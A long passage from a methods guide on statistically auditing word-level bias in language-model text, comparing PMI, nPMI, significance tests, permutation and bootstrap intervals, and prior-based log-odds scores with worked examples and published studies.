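Smoothing by powers doesn't change the bias score, because it changes only P(w), which cancels. If the auditor instead smooths the groups' shares of the text, every score shifts by the same constant and the ranking stays the same. Levy and colleagues also study a "shifted" PMI, which subtracts a constant from every value, but this constant also cancels in the bias score.

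Squaring does not cancel, but it has no effect on the ranking either. The difference between the two squared scores is

PMI²(w, GI) − PMI²(w, GC) = 2 × bias score(w) + log [ P(GI) / P(GC) ]

The last term depends only on how much text each group has. If they have the same amount, the term is zero and every score doubles, so the order doesn't change. C goes from 1.39 to 2.77 and A from 0.69 to 1.39.

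Normalising by the joint probability still has an effect after the subtraction, because the two PMI values have different divisors. For A, the joint probability with the group of interest is 120 / 200,000, since the two groups together have 200,000 units of text. The PMI is 0.288 and the divisor is 7.42, which gives an nPMI of 0.039. The control group's nPMI is −0.050, so the gap is 0.089.

| Expression | nPMI with the group of interest | nPMI with the control group | nPMI gap | Raw bias score |
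|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.039 | −0.050 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.030 | −0.039 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.043 | −0.075 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.073 | −1 | 1.07 | infinite |
| E | 0.016 | −0.017 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Normalising separates A from B and reduces C's score from double A's to about a third higher. The divisors depend on the logarithm of the frequency, which changes slowly, so although A's counts are 30 and 60 times C's, C's divisors are only about one and a half times A's. C's standard error, by contrast, is about seven times A's.

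Zero counts also remain a problem. D's gap is finite only because nPMI has a lower limit of −1, and every expression missing from the control texts gets that value. The spelling mistake that occurs once would have a gap of 1.06, almost as large as D's and far larger than that of any expression found in both groups.

### nPMI on image labels

The main argument for using nPMI to measure bias comes from a study of image labels, *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021). The researchers looked for labels that an image classifier tends to assign together with "man" or "woman". They used the Open Images Dataset, a public collection of millions of photos with almost 20,000 possible labels, such as "car", "smile" and "lipstick". Checking so many labels by hand is expensive, and human checkers may be biased too. The researchers therefore ignored whether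 a label was correct and counted how often it appeared on the same image as each gender label. An image either has a label or lacks it, so these counts work like text counts.

For each label, they computed its association with "woman" and with "man" and took the difference. They did this with ten measures and compared the 100 labels with the largest differences under each. Each range below runs from the number of images with the rarest of a measure's 100 labels to the number with the most common.

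| Measure | Rarest label in the top 100 | Commonest label in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, PMI squared and "LLR" | 15 | 10,551 |
| nPMI, divided by the log of the joint probability | 34 | 270,748 |
| nPMI, divided by the log of the label's probability | 35 | 562,445 |
| t-test | 960 | 562,445 |
| Sørensen–Dice coefficient | 2,906 | 562,445 |
| Jaccard index | 4,158 | 562,445 |
| demographic parity and Kendall rank correlation | 6,104 | 785,045 |

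Demographic parity is the difference between two rates, such as the share of images labelled "woman" that are also labelled "smile" minus the same share for "man". The Sørensen–Dice and Jaccard measures compare the overlap between two labels with how common the labels are. All three measures favoured common labels and shared about 70 per cent of their top 100 labels. PMI squared and Sørensen–Dice shared only seven.

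The labels most tied to women under demographic parity included "happiness", "fashion" and "beauty". Under PMI they included "Dido flip" (a hairstyle), "treggings" and "lace wig". The nPMI list mixed common and rare labels, with "long hair", on 56,832 images, close to "Dido flip", on 140.

Aka and colleagues prefer nPMI because of this mixture. Strictly, how common a label is affects the difference between two nPMI values but not the difference between two PMI values. They confirmed such predictions by adding an invented label to the data and changing its count while keeping its ratio between the genders fixed. In practice, though, PMI's top 100 contained only fairly rare labels, because a label can reach a very high ratio when it appears with the other gender in just one image. Aka and colleagues argue that common labels with smaller ratios also need checking, since they affect far more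 images, and that nPMI helps find them.

They also considered sorting the labels into frequency bands and ranking each band separately, but rejected the idea. A company that blocks a model's release when a label's bias exceeds a limit would need a separate limit for every band, and they say that setting even one is painful. Bands are also a manual form of normalising, with a jump at each boundary.

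The case for nPMI is weaker than the ranges suggest. The top 100 labels under both nPMI and PMI include some that appeared with one of the two gender labels on only one image, so nPMI still has the problem that Aka and colleagues identified in PMI. Dividing a score that is mostly luck by 10 or 12 makes it smaller but no less dependent on chance. The division changes which noisy labels rank highest and lets in some common ones, but it does not account for the standard error. The study also had no independent list of labels that the classifier really treats differently for men and women. A mixture of rare and common labels may be more useful to read, but it does not show that the ranking is more accurate.

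The objection to bands applies mainly to automatic limits. An auditor who reads the results can take the top 20 expressions from each band instead of setting a limit. Expressions in the same band have similar counts and therefore roughly similar standard errors, so a raw ranking within a band is much fairer than one across all frequencies. With bands of 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and 100 or more total occurrences, the auditor would compare C with other rare expressions and A with E.

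Aka and colleagues use "log-likelihood ratio", or "LLR", to mean the logarithm of a label's probability of appearing with "woman" divided by its probability of appearing with "man". This differs from the PMI bias score only by a constant, so the two always produce the same ranking. But linguists usually use the name for Dunning's 1993 test, which measures how strong the evidence for a difference is and gives larger values when the same ratio rests on larger counts. Aka and colleagues' finding that "LLR" favours rare labels therefore does not apply to Dunning's test.

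## Error margins and significance tests

Smoothing and normalising make rare expressions less prominent, but they don't show how uncertain each score is. An auditor can show the uncertainty by printing an error margin beside each score. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated model testing from a network of government AI institutes, recommends reporting results with standard errors or intervals.

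### Intervals for the five expressions

Valentini and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval as the bias score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For A, the standard error is 0.158, so the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00. The last column of the table gives each interval as a range of ratios.

| Expression | Counts | Bias score | 95% interval | As a ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 and 60 | 0.69 | 0.38 to 1.00 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
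| B | 12 and 6 | 0.69 | −0.29 to 1.67 | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| C | 4 and 1 | 1.39 | −0.81 to 3.58 | 0.45 to 36 |
| D | 15 and 0 | infinite | 1.28 or more | 3.6 or more |
| E | 900 and 750 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.28 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

If the auditor generated many batches of text and computed an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true score. B's interval includes zero, so the model may use B equally often for both groups, or five times as often for the group of interest. An expression with 900 occurrences in each group would also have an interval that includes zero, from −0.09 to 0.09, but the auditor could rule out any difference larger than about 10 per cent.

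The standard error formula doesn't work for D because one of its counts is zero, but treating each occurrence as a weighted coin toss gives a lower limit of 3.6 for the ratio. If the model uses D 3.6 times as often for the group of interest, each occurrence has a 78 per cent chance of falling in that group's texts, and the chance that all 15 do is only 2.5 per cent. A smaller ratio would make this result less likely. There is no upper limit, because the control texts contain no occurrences from which to estimate a rate.

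Ranking expressions by the lower end of the interval gives D, A, E, B, C. This puts C last without requiring the auditor to choose a constant. For expressions that lean towards the control group, the auditor would use the upper end. The intervals of the top-ranked expressions still somewhat overstate the association, because ranking favours expressions whose association looks strong by chance.

### Dunning's test

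An auditor can also calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the counts if the model were equally likely to use the expression for either group. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Many tests obtain the p-value from a normal distribution. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that this can be badly wrong for rare words. If a word is expected to occur 0.1 times in 100 words of text, the chance that it occurs at least once is 9.5 per cent. The normal distribution puts that chance at 0.22 per cent, which is about 40 times too low. For a word expected 0.01 times, the normal distribution makes even a single occurrence look practically impossible.

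Dunning's alternative, the log-likelihood ratio test, compares two explanations of the counts. Under one, both groups share a single rate. Under the other, each group has its own. The test uses the binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses, to work out how probable the counts are under each explanation with its best-fitting rates. The statistic is minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For an expression that makes up a small part of the text, this is very nearly

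G² = 2 × [ a × log(a / Eₐ) + b × log(b / E_b) ]

Here a and b are the two counts, and Eₐ and E_b are the counts expected if the rates were equal. With equal amounts of text, both expected counts are half the total. For A, both are 90, so the statistic is 2 × [120 × log(120/90) + 60 × log(60/90)] = 20.4. A zero count adds nothing to the statistic, because x × log(x) approaches zero as x does, so D's statistic is 2 × 15 × log(2) = 20.8.

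If the groups don't differ and the counts are reasonably large, G² exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, so 3.84 is the usual threshold. The last column below gives exact p-values, found by counting the ways the occurrences could be divided between the groups.

| Expression | G² | p-value from G² | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.4 | 0.000006 | 0.000009 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
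| C | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.375 |
| D | 20.8 | 0.000005 | 0.00006 |
| E | 13.7 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Dunning tried the log-likelihood ratio test on pairs of neighbouring words in about 32,000 words of text from a Swiss bank. Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard method at the time, relies on the normal approximation and divides by the expected count, which is tiny for rare pairs. It gave a score of 31,777 to "sees posibilities", a misspelling that occurred once, and only 525 to "the Swiss", which occurred 110 times. The log-likelihood ratio test ranked "the Swiss" first with a score of 271 and gave the misspelling about 23.

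The threshold of 3.84 is an approximation that is too lenient for very small counts. If the groups have equal amounts of text, an expression that occurs three times, always for the same group, has a G² of 4.2 and passes. Chance would produce such a split a quarter of the time. For rare expressions, an auditor should use the exact p-value, which most statistical software can compute.

### Strong evidence of a small difference

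G² grows with the amount of text as well as with the size of the difference. A and B have the same ratio, but A's G² is ten times B's. E's ratio is only 1.2, but its G² is almost seven times B's. Ranking expressions by G² therefore favours common words, much as ranking them by a raw bias score favours rare ones.

Kilgarriff argues in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (2005) that, with enough data, almost any two things are related. A thousand supermarket receipts might be enough to show that people buy strawberries and cream together. A billion would probably also be enough to show some link between cat food and shoe polish, perhaps because people buy both more often on Saturdays. Similarly, changing "glasses" to "blind" in a prompt probably shifts the rate of nearly every word a little, and in a large enough audit, most of these shifts would be statistically significant.

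In *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, Mildenberger (2023) recommends filtering expressions by significance and ranking the rest by log ratio. In the table, this removes B and C and leaves D, A and E, in that order. In a very large audit, it also makes sense to require a minimum ratio, such as 1.2, so that trivial differences don't fill the list.

### Testing thousands of expressions

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable for one expression chosen in advance, but if an auditor tests 10,000 expressions and the model treats the groups identically, about 500 will look significant. Dunning's test can produce even more false alarms when most of the expressions are very rare. In the earlier example, 8,000 expressions occurred four times each. About 1,000 of those would fall entirely in one group by chance, and every one would pass the 3.84 threshold.

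The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent but discards many real differences. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a milder procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the expressions that pass. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and keeps its expression and every one before it.

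The next table adds five invented expressions, F to J, to the original five. With ten tests, the limit rises by 0.005 at each rank.

| Rank | Expression | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.000009 | 0.005 | keep |
| 2 | D | 0.00006 | 0.010 | keep |
| 3 | E | 0.0002 | 0.015 | keep |
| 4 | F | 0.021 | 0.020 | keep |
| 5 | G | 0.024 | 0.025 | keep |
| 6 | H | 0.041 | 0.030 | drop |
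| 7 | B | 0.24 | 0.035 | drop |
| 8 | C | 0.375 | 0.040 | drop |
| 9 | I | 0.62 | 0.045 | drop |
| 10 | J | 0.88 | 0.050 | drop |

G is the last expression whose p-value is within its limit, so F stays too, although its p-value is slightly above its own limit. H drops out even though its p-value is below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction would set a limit of 0.005 for every expression and keep only A, D and E.

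Testing more expressions makes the limits stricter. Among 10,000 expressions, the limit at rank 1 is 0.000005, so even A would fail if no other expression had a p-value as small. It therefore helps to first remove expressions that are too rare to pass. When both groups have equal amounts of text, an expression that occurs five times or fewer can never have an exact p-value below 0.06. Dropping 8,000 such expressions makes every limit five times as high, and A passes. This is valid as long as the auditor selects by the combined count from both groups, which doesn't show how the occurrences split between them.

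### Fifteen occurrences in three stories

Everything so far assumes that each occurrence is independent evidence. This assumption is the most likely to fail, and no correction for multiple testing can fix the problem.

Suppose all 15 occurrences of D come from three stories about blind characters, as in the earlier "piano" example. The exact p-value of 0.00006 treats them as 15 independent coin tosses. To test stories instead of occurrences, the auditor can swap the "blind" and "control" labels within each minimal pair. If D had nothing to do with blindness, each story that contains it would be equally likely to have either label.

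Pairs without D don't affect the result, so only three swaps matter, and they allow eight arrangements. All three stories fall on the side of the group of interest in one arrangement, as in the real data, and on the control side in another, which is just as extreme. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. If D appeared in a different story each time, 15 pairs would matter and the p-value would again be 0.00006. An expression must appear in at least six pairs before this test can give a p-value below 0.05.

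The same problem occurs in real text. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared British fiction by men and women. The name "Matilda" occurred 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, and Dunning's test gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences were in one man's book, and only four of the women's texts contained the name. A test that treated each text as a unit gave a p-value of 0.78.

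Proper names are easy to spot as false results, but others can look like real findings. In tests that treated every word as independent, men appeared to use "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often than women. Lijffijt and colleagues point out that this could easily be mistaken for a male interest in space and direction. When they allowed for variation between texts, the differences were no longer significant.

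### Tests on groups that don't differ

To find out how often such errors occur, Kilgarriff randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, into two halves, so any difference between the halves was due to chance. For each word, he measured the gap between its actual and expected counts, using a statistic that would average 0.5 if words occurred independently. The statistic averaged 18.8 for the ten most common words and 1.2 even for the rarest group.

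Lijffijt and colleagues checked six significance tests in the same way. They took the first 2,000 words of 400 fiction texts, split the texts at random into two groups of 200, and tested 3,302 words that each occurred at least 50 times. They repeated the split and the tests 500 times. When the groups don't differ, a sound test gives a p-value below 0.05 about 5 per cent of the time, below 0.5 about half of the time, and likewise for other thresholds. Dunning's test clearly departed from this pattern for 65 per cent of the words, and the chi-squared test for 57.6 per cent.

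Three tests that treat each text as a unit failed for fewer than 5 per cent of words: the t-test, which compares average rates per text; the Wilcoxon test, which compares the texts' ranks; and a bootstrap test, which draws new samples of whole texts. The bootstrap and Wilcoxon tests did best, failing for 3.6 per cent of words, all of them infrequent and concentrated in few texts. For words that occurred only 20 to 50 times, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test failed for nearly half, while the bootstrap failed for fewer.

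Dunning's test failed even for some very common, evenly spread words, so a higher minimum count would not have solved the problem. When Lijffijt and colleagues shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, the test gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9 per cent of words, which shows that the failures came from the way words cluster within texts.

Kilgarriff concluded from his experiment that significance tests are rarely useful for large collections of text. Lijffijt and colleagues accept that words are not independent, but argue that this is a reason to choose a better test. Their results support this, since tests based on whole texts mostly behaved as they should on groups that didn't differ. Kilgarriff's other objection, that trivial differences become significant with enough text, applies even to a sound test.

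### A permutation test for minimal pairs

A permutation test extends the label swapping used for D to every expression. Mildenberger describes a version for two collections of separate texts. The steps for minimal pairs are as follows.

1. Compute the bias score of every expression, adding a small amount to the counts so that none is infinite.
2. Toss a coin for each pair of prompts. If it lands heads, swap the labels of all the stories from that pair.
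3. Recompute every score with the new labels and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times.
5. For each expression, count the shuffles that gave a score at least as far from zero as the real one. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

Adding 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, which prevents a p-value of zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is too large to meet the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg limit in a search through 10,000 expressions. Meeting that limit would take about 200,000 shuffles. Mildenberger suggests running a small number of shuffles for all expressions, then more for those with small p-values.

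If the texts are not paired, the auditor shuffles the labels across all of them. This requires the two collections to be alike in length and type. If one group has more stories about work, for instance, the auditor should shuffle the labels of work stories only among those stories.

Mildenberger applied the ordinary log-likelihood test to 1,844 transcripts from the Irish parliament, comparing the 1990s with the 2000s. It marked about 40 per cent of 193,170 words as significant at the 5 per cent level. When he assigned the transcripts to the two periods at random, the log-likelihood test still usually marked far more than the expected 5 per cent of words, while the permutation test usually did not.

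Permutation tests need enough units to shuffle. Valentini and colleagues tested embedding scores for occupations by shuffling the 16 gendered words in their two lists. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only two occupations were significant, whereas a count-based test found most of them significant. They attribute the difference to the short lists, but the count-based test also assumes that occurrences are independent, so it probably finds too many significant occupations.

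### A bootstrap interval

A permutation test gives a p-value but no error margin. The auditor can use the bootstrap to get a margin that accounts for clustering. It simulates new batches by drawing repeatedly from the existing one.

1. From the prompt pairs used in the audit, draw the same number at random, putting each back after drawing it. Some pairs will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
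2. Take all the stories from the drawn pairs and compute the bias score, again with a small amount added to the counts.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the scores.
4. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Suppose the audit has 100 prompt pairs with one story per group, and D appears in three of the pairs. About 5 per cent of the bootstrap samples will contain none of those three pairs. In those samples, D never occurs in either group and its score is zero, so the interval starts at zero. The interval based on 15 separate occurrences started at 1.28.

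The bootstrap only resamples stories the model has already written. D appears in none of the control stories, so it can't appear in a control resample, and the upper end of its interval depends entirely on the amount added to the counts.

### Texts or prompts as the unit

When an auditor runs each prompt several times, it is less clear which answers count as independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which discusses psychological research on language models, notes that answers to the same prompt in fresh conversations may be independent samples of what the model would write for that prompt. Treating them as if they came from different people makes intervals too narrow.

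The right unit depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. An auditor interested only in stories about Ana's work meeting can treat each story as a unit. For claims about how a model portrays blind people in general, the prompts are a sample of possible situations, so each pair of prompts should count as one unit. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for tests of AI ability. One measure covers only the questions in a test, while the other covers the wider range of similar questions and needs wider intervals.

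Grouping answers by prompt can considerably reduce the apparent size of a study. In one analysis in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 670 generated answers came from only 52 distinct prompts once paraphrases were grouped with their originals. The paper bases its main statistics on these groups.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated standard errors to account for clusters of questions that share a passage or are translations of each other. The standard error became about 1.9 times as large on a multilingual maths test and three times as large on a reading test. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The same reasoning supports comparing stories within minimal pairs. A story set at a work meeting will mention colleagues whichever group Ana belongs to,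 and this comparison removes that shared variation.

### The cost of repeating prompts

Survey statisticians use a simple formula, the design effect, to estimate the cost of clustering. If each prompt yields m stories and the correlation between stories from the same prompt is ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If an auditor generates ten stories per prompt and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. A sample of 1,000 stories then gives about as much information as 270 independent ones, and every interval becomes 1.9 times as wide. A's interval would run from about 0.10 to 1.29, still above zero. E's interval would just include zero, although its p-value was 0.0002 when each occurrence was counted separately.

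Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this effect on school maths problems generated from templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. The effect is likely to be smaller for most story prompts, because variants of one maths template were nearly interchangeable, with a ρ of about 0.74.

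A bootstrap cannot fully make up for having too few sources. In Qiu's experiments, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On a programming test, the figure was 53% with tasks from only two software projects and zero with one, because a single project left nothing to resample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise advises against relying on the bootstrap by default when there are few clusters, and says no single number of clusters is always enough.

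Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from a pilot study or earlier results and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly. For average scores, this restored coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent. An auditor could do the same with a small pilot of several stories per prompt, but ρ will differ between expressions. Whether "piano" appears may depend almost entirely on the plot, while "inspiring" could appear in any setting.

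## Log-odds scores with a prior

A bias score measures the size of a difference, and a p-value measures the strength of the evidence for it. The main alternative to the raw bias score combines both in one number. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed this score in *Fightin' Words* to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. Their main example was the debate on abortion in 1999 and 2000. They reduced words to stems, so "babi" covers both "baby" and "babies".

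Simpler measures gave poor results. Subtracting one party's rate for each word from the other's produced lists dominated by common words such as "to" and "the". Using log odds with 0.5 added to each count produced lists dominated by obscure words such as "Chines" and "bankruptci". "Bankruptci" had some relevance, because one Democrat had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from escaping fines through bankruptcy, but few people would call it central to the debate.

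### The formula

The method adds expected counts (the prior) to both groups, takes the difference in log odds and divides it by its standard error. Let a and b be the expression's counts in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ the groups' totals. The prior works like an imaginary text of α₀ words in which the expression occurs α times. In simplified notation, the original equations are

δ = log [ (a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α) ] − log [ (b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α) ]

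σ² ≈ 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

z = δ / σ

The auditor takes the expression's rate from a reference text and chooses a larger α₀ for a stronger prior. With α₀ = 10,000, the prior might add 500 occurrences of "the" and less than one of "ballgown".

Suppose the auditor pools the two groups' texts and uses them as the reference. Then α is the expression's combined count and α₀ is 200,000. For A, α is 180, so the counts become 300 and 240. The difference in log odds is 0.22, the standard error is 0.087, and z is 2.6.

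| Expression | Counts | After adding the prior | δ | σ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 and 60 | 300 and 240 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| B | 12 and 6 | 30 and 24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 and 1 | 9 and 6 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| D | 15 and 0 | 30 and 15 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| E | 900 and 750 | 2,550 and 2,400 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.1 |
| spelling mistake | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.6 |

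With the prior, noise no longer tops the ranking. C, which had the highest finite raw score, is now level with B, and the spelling mistake comes last. D has a finite score without any special treatment.

But E, which is only 1.2 times as common in the group of interest, now passes the usual threshold of 1.96 and has almost the same score as D. Like G², z grows with the amount of text, so ranking by it favours frequent words. Ten times as much text at the same rates would make every z about 3.2 times as large. "The" makes up roughly 5 per cent of English text, so even a 2 per cent difference in its rate would pass the threshold once the two groups together had just over two million words.

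Like Dunning's test, the formula treats every occurrence as independent. If D's 15 occurrences came from three of 100 stories, counting stories instead of occurrences would lower its z from 2.2 to about 1.0.

### How the prior changes the threshold

A prior makes the test stricter because it adds the same occurrences to both groups, which dilutes the difference between them. With the pooled prior, A's z falls from 4.4 to 2.6 and E's from 3.7 to 2.1. If the groups are the same size and the prior is c times as large as their combined text, z falls by a factor of about √(1 + 2c). Here c is 1, so the factor is √3, or about 1.7.

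Passing a threshold of 1.96 with this prior therefore takes as much evidence as passing 3.4 without one. If the model treated both groups alike and occurrences were independent, about 7 in 10,000 reasonably common expressions would pass, instead of the usual 500. The size of the prior can matter as much as the threshold, so an auditor should report both.

### The choice of reference text

A pooled prior lowers every z by a similar factor, so it hardly changes the order of expressions found in both groups. The order in the table comes mostly from dividing by the standard error. A prior taken from a separate reference text can change the order.

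Monroe and colleagues first tried a weak prior that was the same for every word, but function words such as "the", "of" and "be" were still too prominent. They then based the prior on word rates in Senate speeches on many topics and set its size at 500 words per party per day. In the Republican top 20, "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be". "The" is about as common in other Senate speeches as in those on abortion, so the prior adds many occurrences of it, which shrinks the difference between the parties. "Infant" is presumably much rarer in other speeches, so its difference shrinks less.

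Monroe and colleagues prefer this to deleting a standard list of function words, which would also remove "her", a word with obvious political content in a debate about abortion. They admit that their prior uses some data twice, because it draws on speeches on all topics, including abortion. But nearly all of the prior came from other speeches, whereas a pooled prior consists entirely of the texts being tested.

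### Marked Personas

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to text written by language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 90 personas for each of 15 groups, which combined five races or ethnicities with three genders. This gave 2,700 personas. A typical prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

The prior came from the other texts in the dataset. A word was kept if its z-score was above 1.96 against each relevant control group (white people, men or both).

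The words for Latinas included "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm". Cheng and colleagues link these words to tropicalism, a trope that reduces Latin American women to bright colours, dancing and sexuality. A sentiment program rated none of the top words for any group as negative.

Some of the words contradicted old stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a top word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may result from attempts to reduce bias. But mentioning independence only when describing women still implies that it is unusual in a woman.

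The method also found differences in a set of 30 stories per group. For the unmarked groups, the only significant words apart from explicit descriptions were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". "Martial arts" stood out in stories about Asian people, while "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" stood out in stories about marked groups, especially women of colour.

Two other methods, a classifier and a measure of how far two word distributions diverge, picked out many of the same words from the personas, so the main findings probably don't depend on the prior. But the top words for white personas included "or", "could" and "be", and those for Middle Eastern personas included "the", which shows that the log-odds method tends to rank frequent words highly.

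Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with those people wrote for an earlier study by Kambhatla and colleagues, which asked Black and white Americans to describe themselves, and to describe themselves as if they were of the other race. Given the same prompt, the models used more words from the stereotype lists than the people did, but the people used a wider range of those words.

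The claim that models stereotype more than people therefore depends on word lists that the same study found unreliable. Comparing the two sets of texts by log-odds would test the claim more directly.

### Calibrated Marked Words

Mickel and colleagues modified the method because it tended to flag common words such as "the" and "be". Its results also changed with corpus size and with differences in group size.

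An invented example shows how the amount of text in each group can affect the score. A word occurs once per 10,000 words in both groups, but the group of interest has 100,000 words of text and the control group has 400,000. The prior is 200,000 words of other text, in which the word is ten times as common.

| | Group of interest | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| occurrences in the texts | 10 | 40 |
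| occurrences added by the prior | 200 | 200 |
| total words, including the prior | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| resulting rate per 10,000 words | 7 | 4 |

The prior pulls the smaller group's estimated rate further towards the prior's rate, so the word gets a z of 5.9 although both groups use it equally often. Making the prior four times as large for the control group would remove this false difference. Comparing 90 personas of Black women with 270 white personas carries the same risk.

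Mickel and colleagues do something similar in their version, Calibrated Marked Words. They scale the prior separately for each group, according to how often a set of calibration words occurs in that group's texts. They also mix two sources, giving a weight of 0.85 to the Brown corpus, a collection of American English published in 1961, and 0.15 to the generated text.

A prior from general English shrinks the scores of common words but barely changes those of topic-specific words. Suppose "github", a website for programmers, occurs 20 times in texts about male engineers and 8 times in an equal amount of text about female engineers. With the pooled counts as the prior, its z is 1.3. The Brown corpus is too old to contain the word, so using it as the prior would add nothing, and z would be 2.2. Including generated text in the mixture keeps the prior above zero, which prevents infinite scores.

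Mickel and colleagues tuned the strength of each source by searching for the setting that produced the most significant words without including common ones. They chose the mixture by trying weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on texts about software engineers, looking for a list with few common words and names that still kept gender-related differences.

The next table gives examples of how the results changed for software engineers whose gender the prompt had specified.

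| Gender | Words lost | Some of the words gained |
|---|---|---|
| men | back, boy, children | github, startup, analytical, cycling, jason |
| women | one, being, i, been | resilience, supportive, imposter, stereotypes, ellie |
| non-binary people | we, were, be, feel, should | activism, storytelling, selfcare, outspoken, casey |

The new lists are easier to interpret, although they still contain first names. For men and women together, the method removed seven words and added more than 180, so it did much more than filter out function words. The removed words include "boy", which has an obvious connection with gender.

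After this tuning, the threshold of 1.96 no longer corresponds to a known rate of false alarms, because for that the researcher must fix the test before seeing the results. Mickel and colleagues chose settings that gave many significant words and kept the gender differences they expected, so the test was tuned partly to let such words pass. Using the settings on other occupations makes the problem less serious but does not reveal the false-alarm rate. An auditor could estimate that rate by running a permutation test with the same settings.

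The pseudocode in their appendix also differs from the original formula by using the control group's total in both denominators. When the groups differ in length, this adds nearly the same amount to every δ. The shift matters most for common words, because their standard errors are very small. If one group has 110,000 words and the other 100,000, and "the" makes up 5 per cent of both, the printed version with a pooled prior gives "the" a z of about 3.0 instead of zero. This may be only a mistake in the printed version, but the code is worth checking before reusing the method.

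Mickel and colleagues then grouped the significant words from all occupations and models into 1,500 clusters by meaning. In 90 per cent of the clusters, the words were at least 50 per cent more prevalent for one gender. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because they had already selected words that differed between genders.

The 30 clusters that also appeared in at least three occupations for every model are more convincing, because chance would rarely produce the same difference so often. Clusters containing "empathy", "passion", "advocate" and "inspiration" were more associated with women, and one containing "sports" and "basketball" was more associated with men.

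### Regularised PMI

Another way to control noise is to penalise every departure from equal rates, as Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) did in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*. They gave models the names of about 250,000 politicians in seven languages and had them fill in a blank beside each name. For English, they kept the 20 most probable adjectives and 20 most probable verbs for each name.

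Stańczak and colleagues first computed plain PMI. Women made up 18 per cent of the English names, so no word could score above 1.73 for women, and "blonde" and "fragile" came close at 1.7. Only 66 of the politicians were non-binary, which raised the maximum for that group to 8.2. "Smaller" scored 5.8 and "militant" 5.7, but the researchers found no pattern in the words and attributed this to a lack of data. These scores suggest that plain PMI is unsuitable for small samples, although an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), describes it as less accurate but suitable for them.

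The regularised version estimates each word's probability for a gender g as

P(w | g) ∝ exp(m_w + η_w,g)

Here m_w reflects how common the word is in general, and η_w,g is its deviation for that gender. Without a penalty, ranking words by η for one gender gives the same order as ranking them by PMI. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the deviations, so a deviation stays at zero unless it improves the model's fit to the data by more than it adds to the penalty.

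When two groups have equal amounts of text, a penalty worth five occurrences affects an expression's score roughly as if five of its occurrences were moved from the group with more to the group with fewer. If that would reverse the difference, the score is zero.

| Expression | Counts | After moving five | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 and 60 | 115 and 65 | 0.57 |
| B | 12 and 6 | reversed | 0 |
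| C | 4 and 1 | reversed | 0 |
| D | 15 and 0 | 10 and 5 | 0.69 |
| E | 900 and 750 | 895 and 755 | 0.17 |

This gives the ranking D, A, E and drops the two expressions with the weakest evidence. A penalty equal to ten occurrences would also remove D, so the auditor still has to choose how strong the penalty should be.

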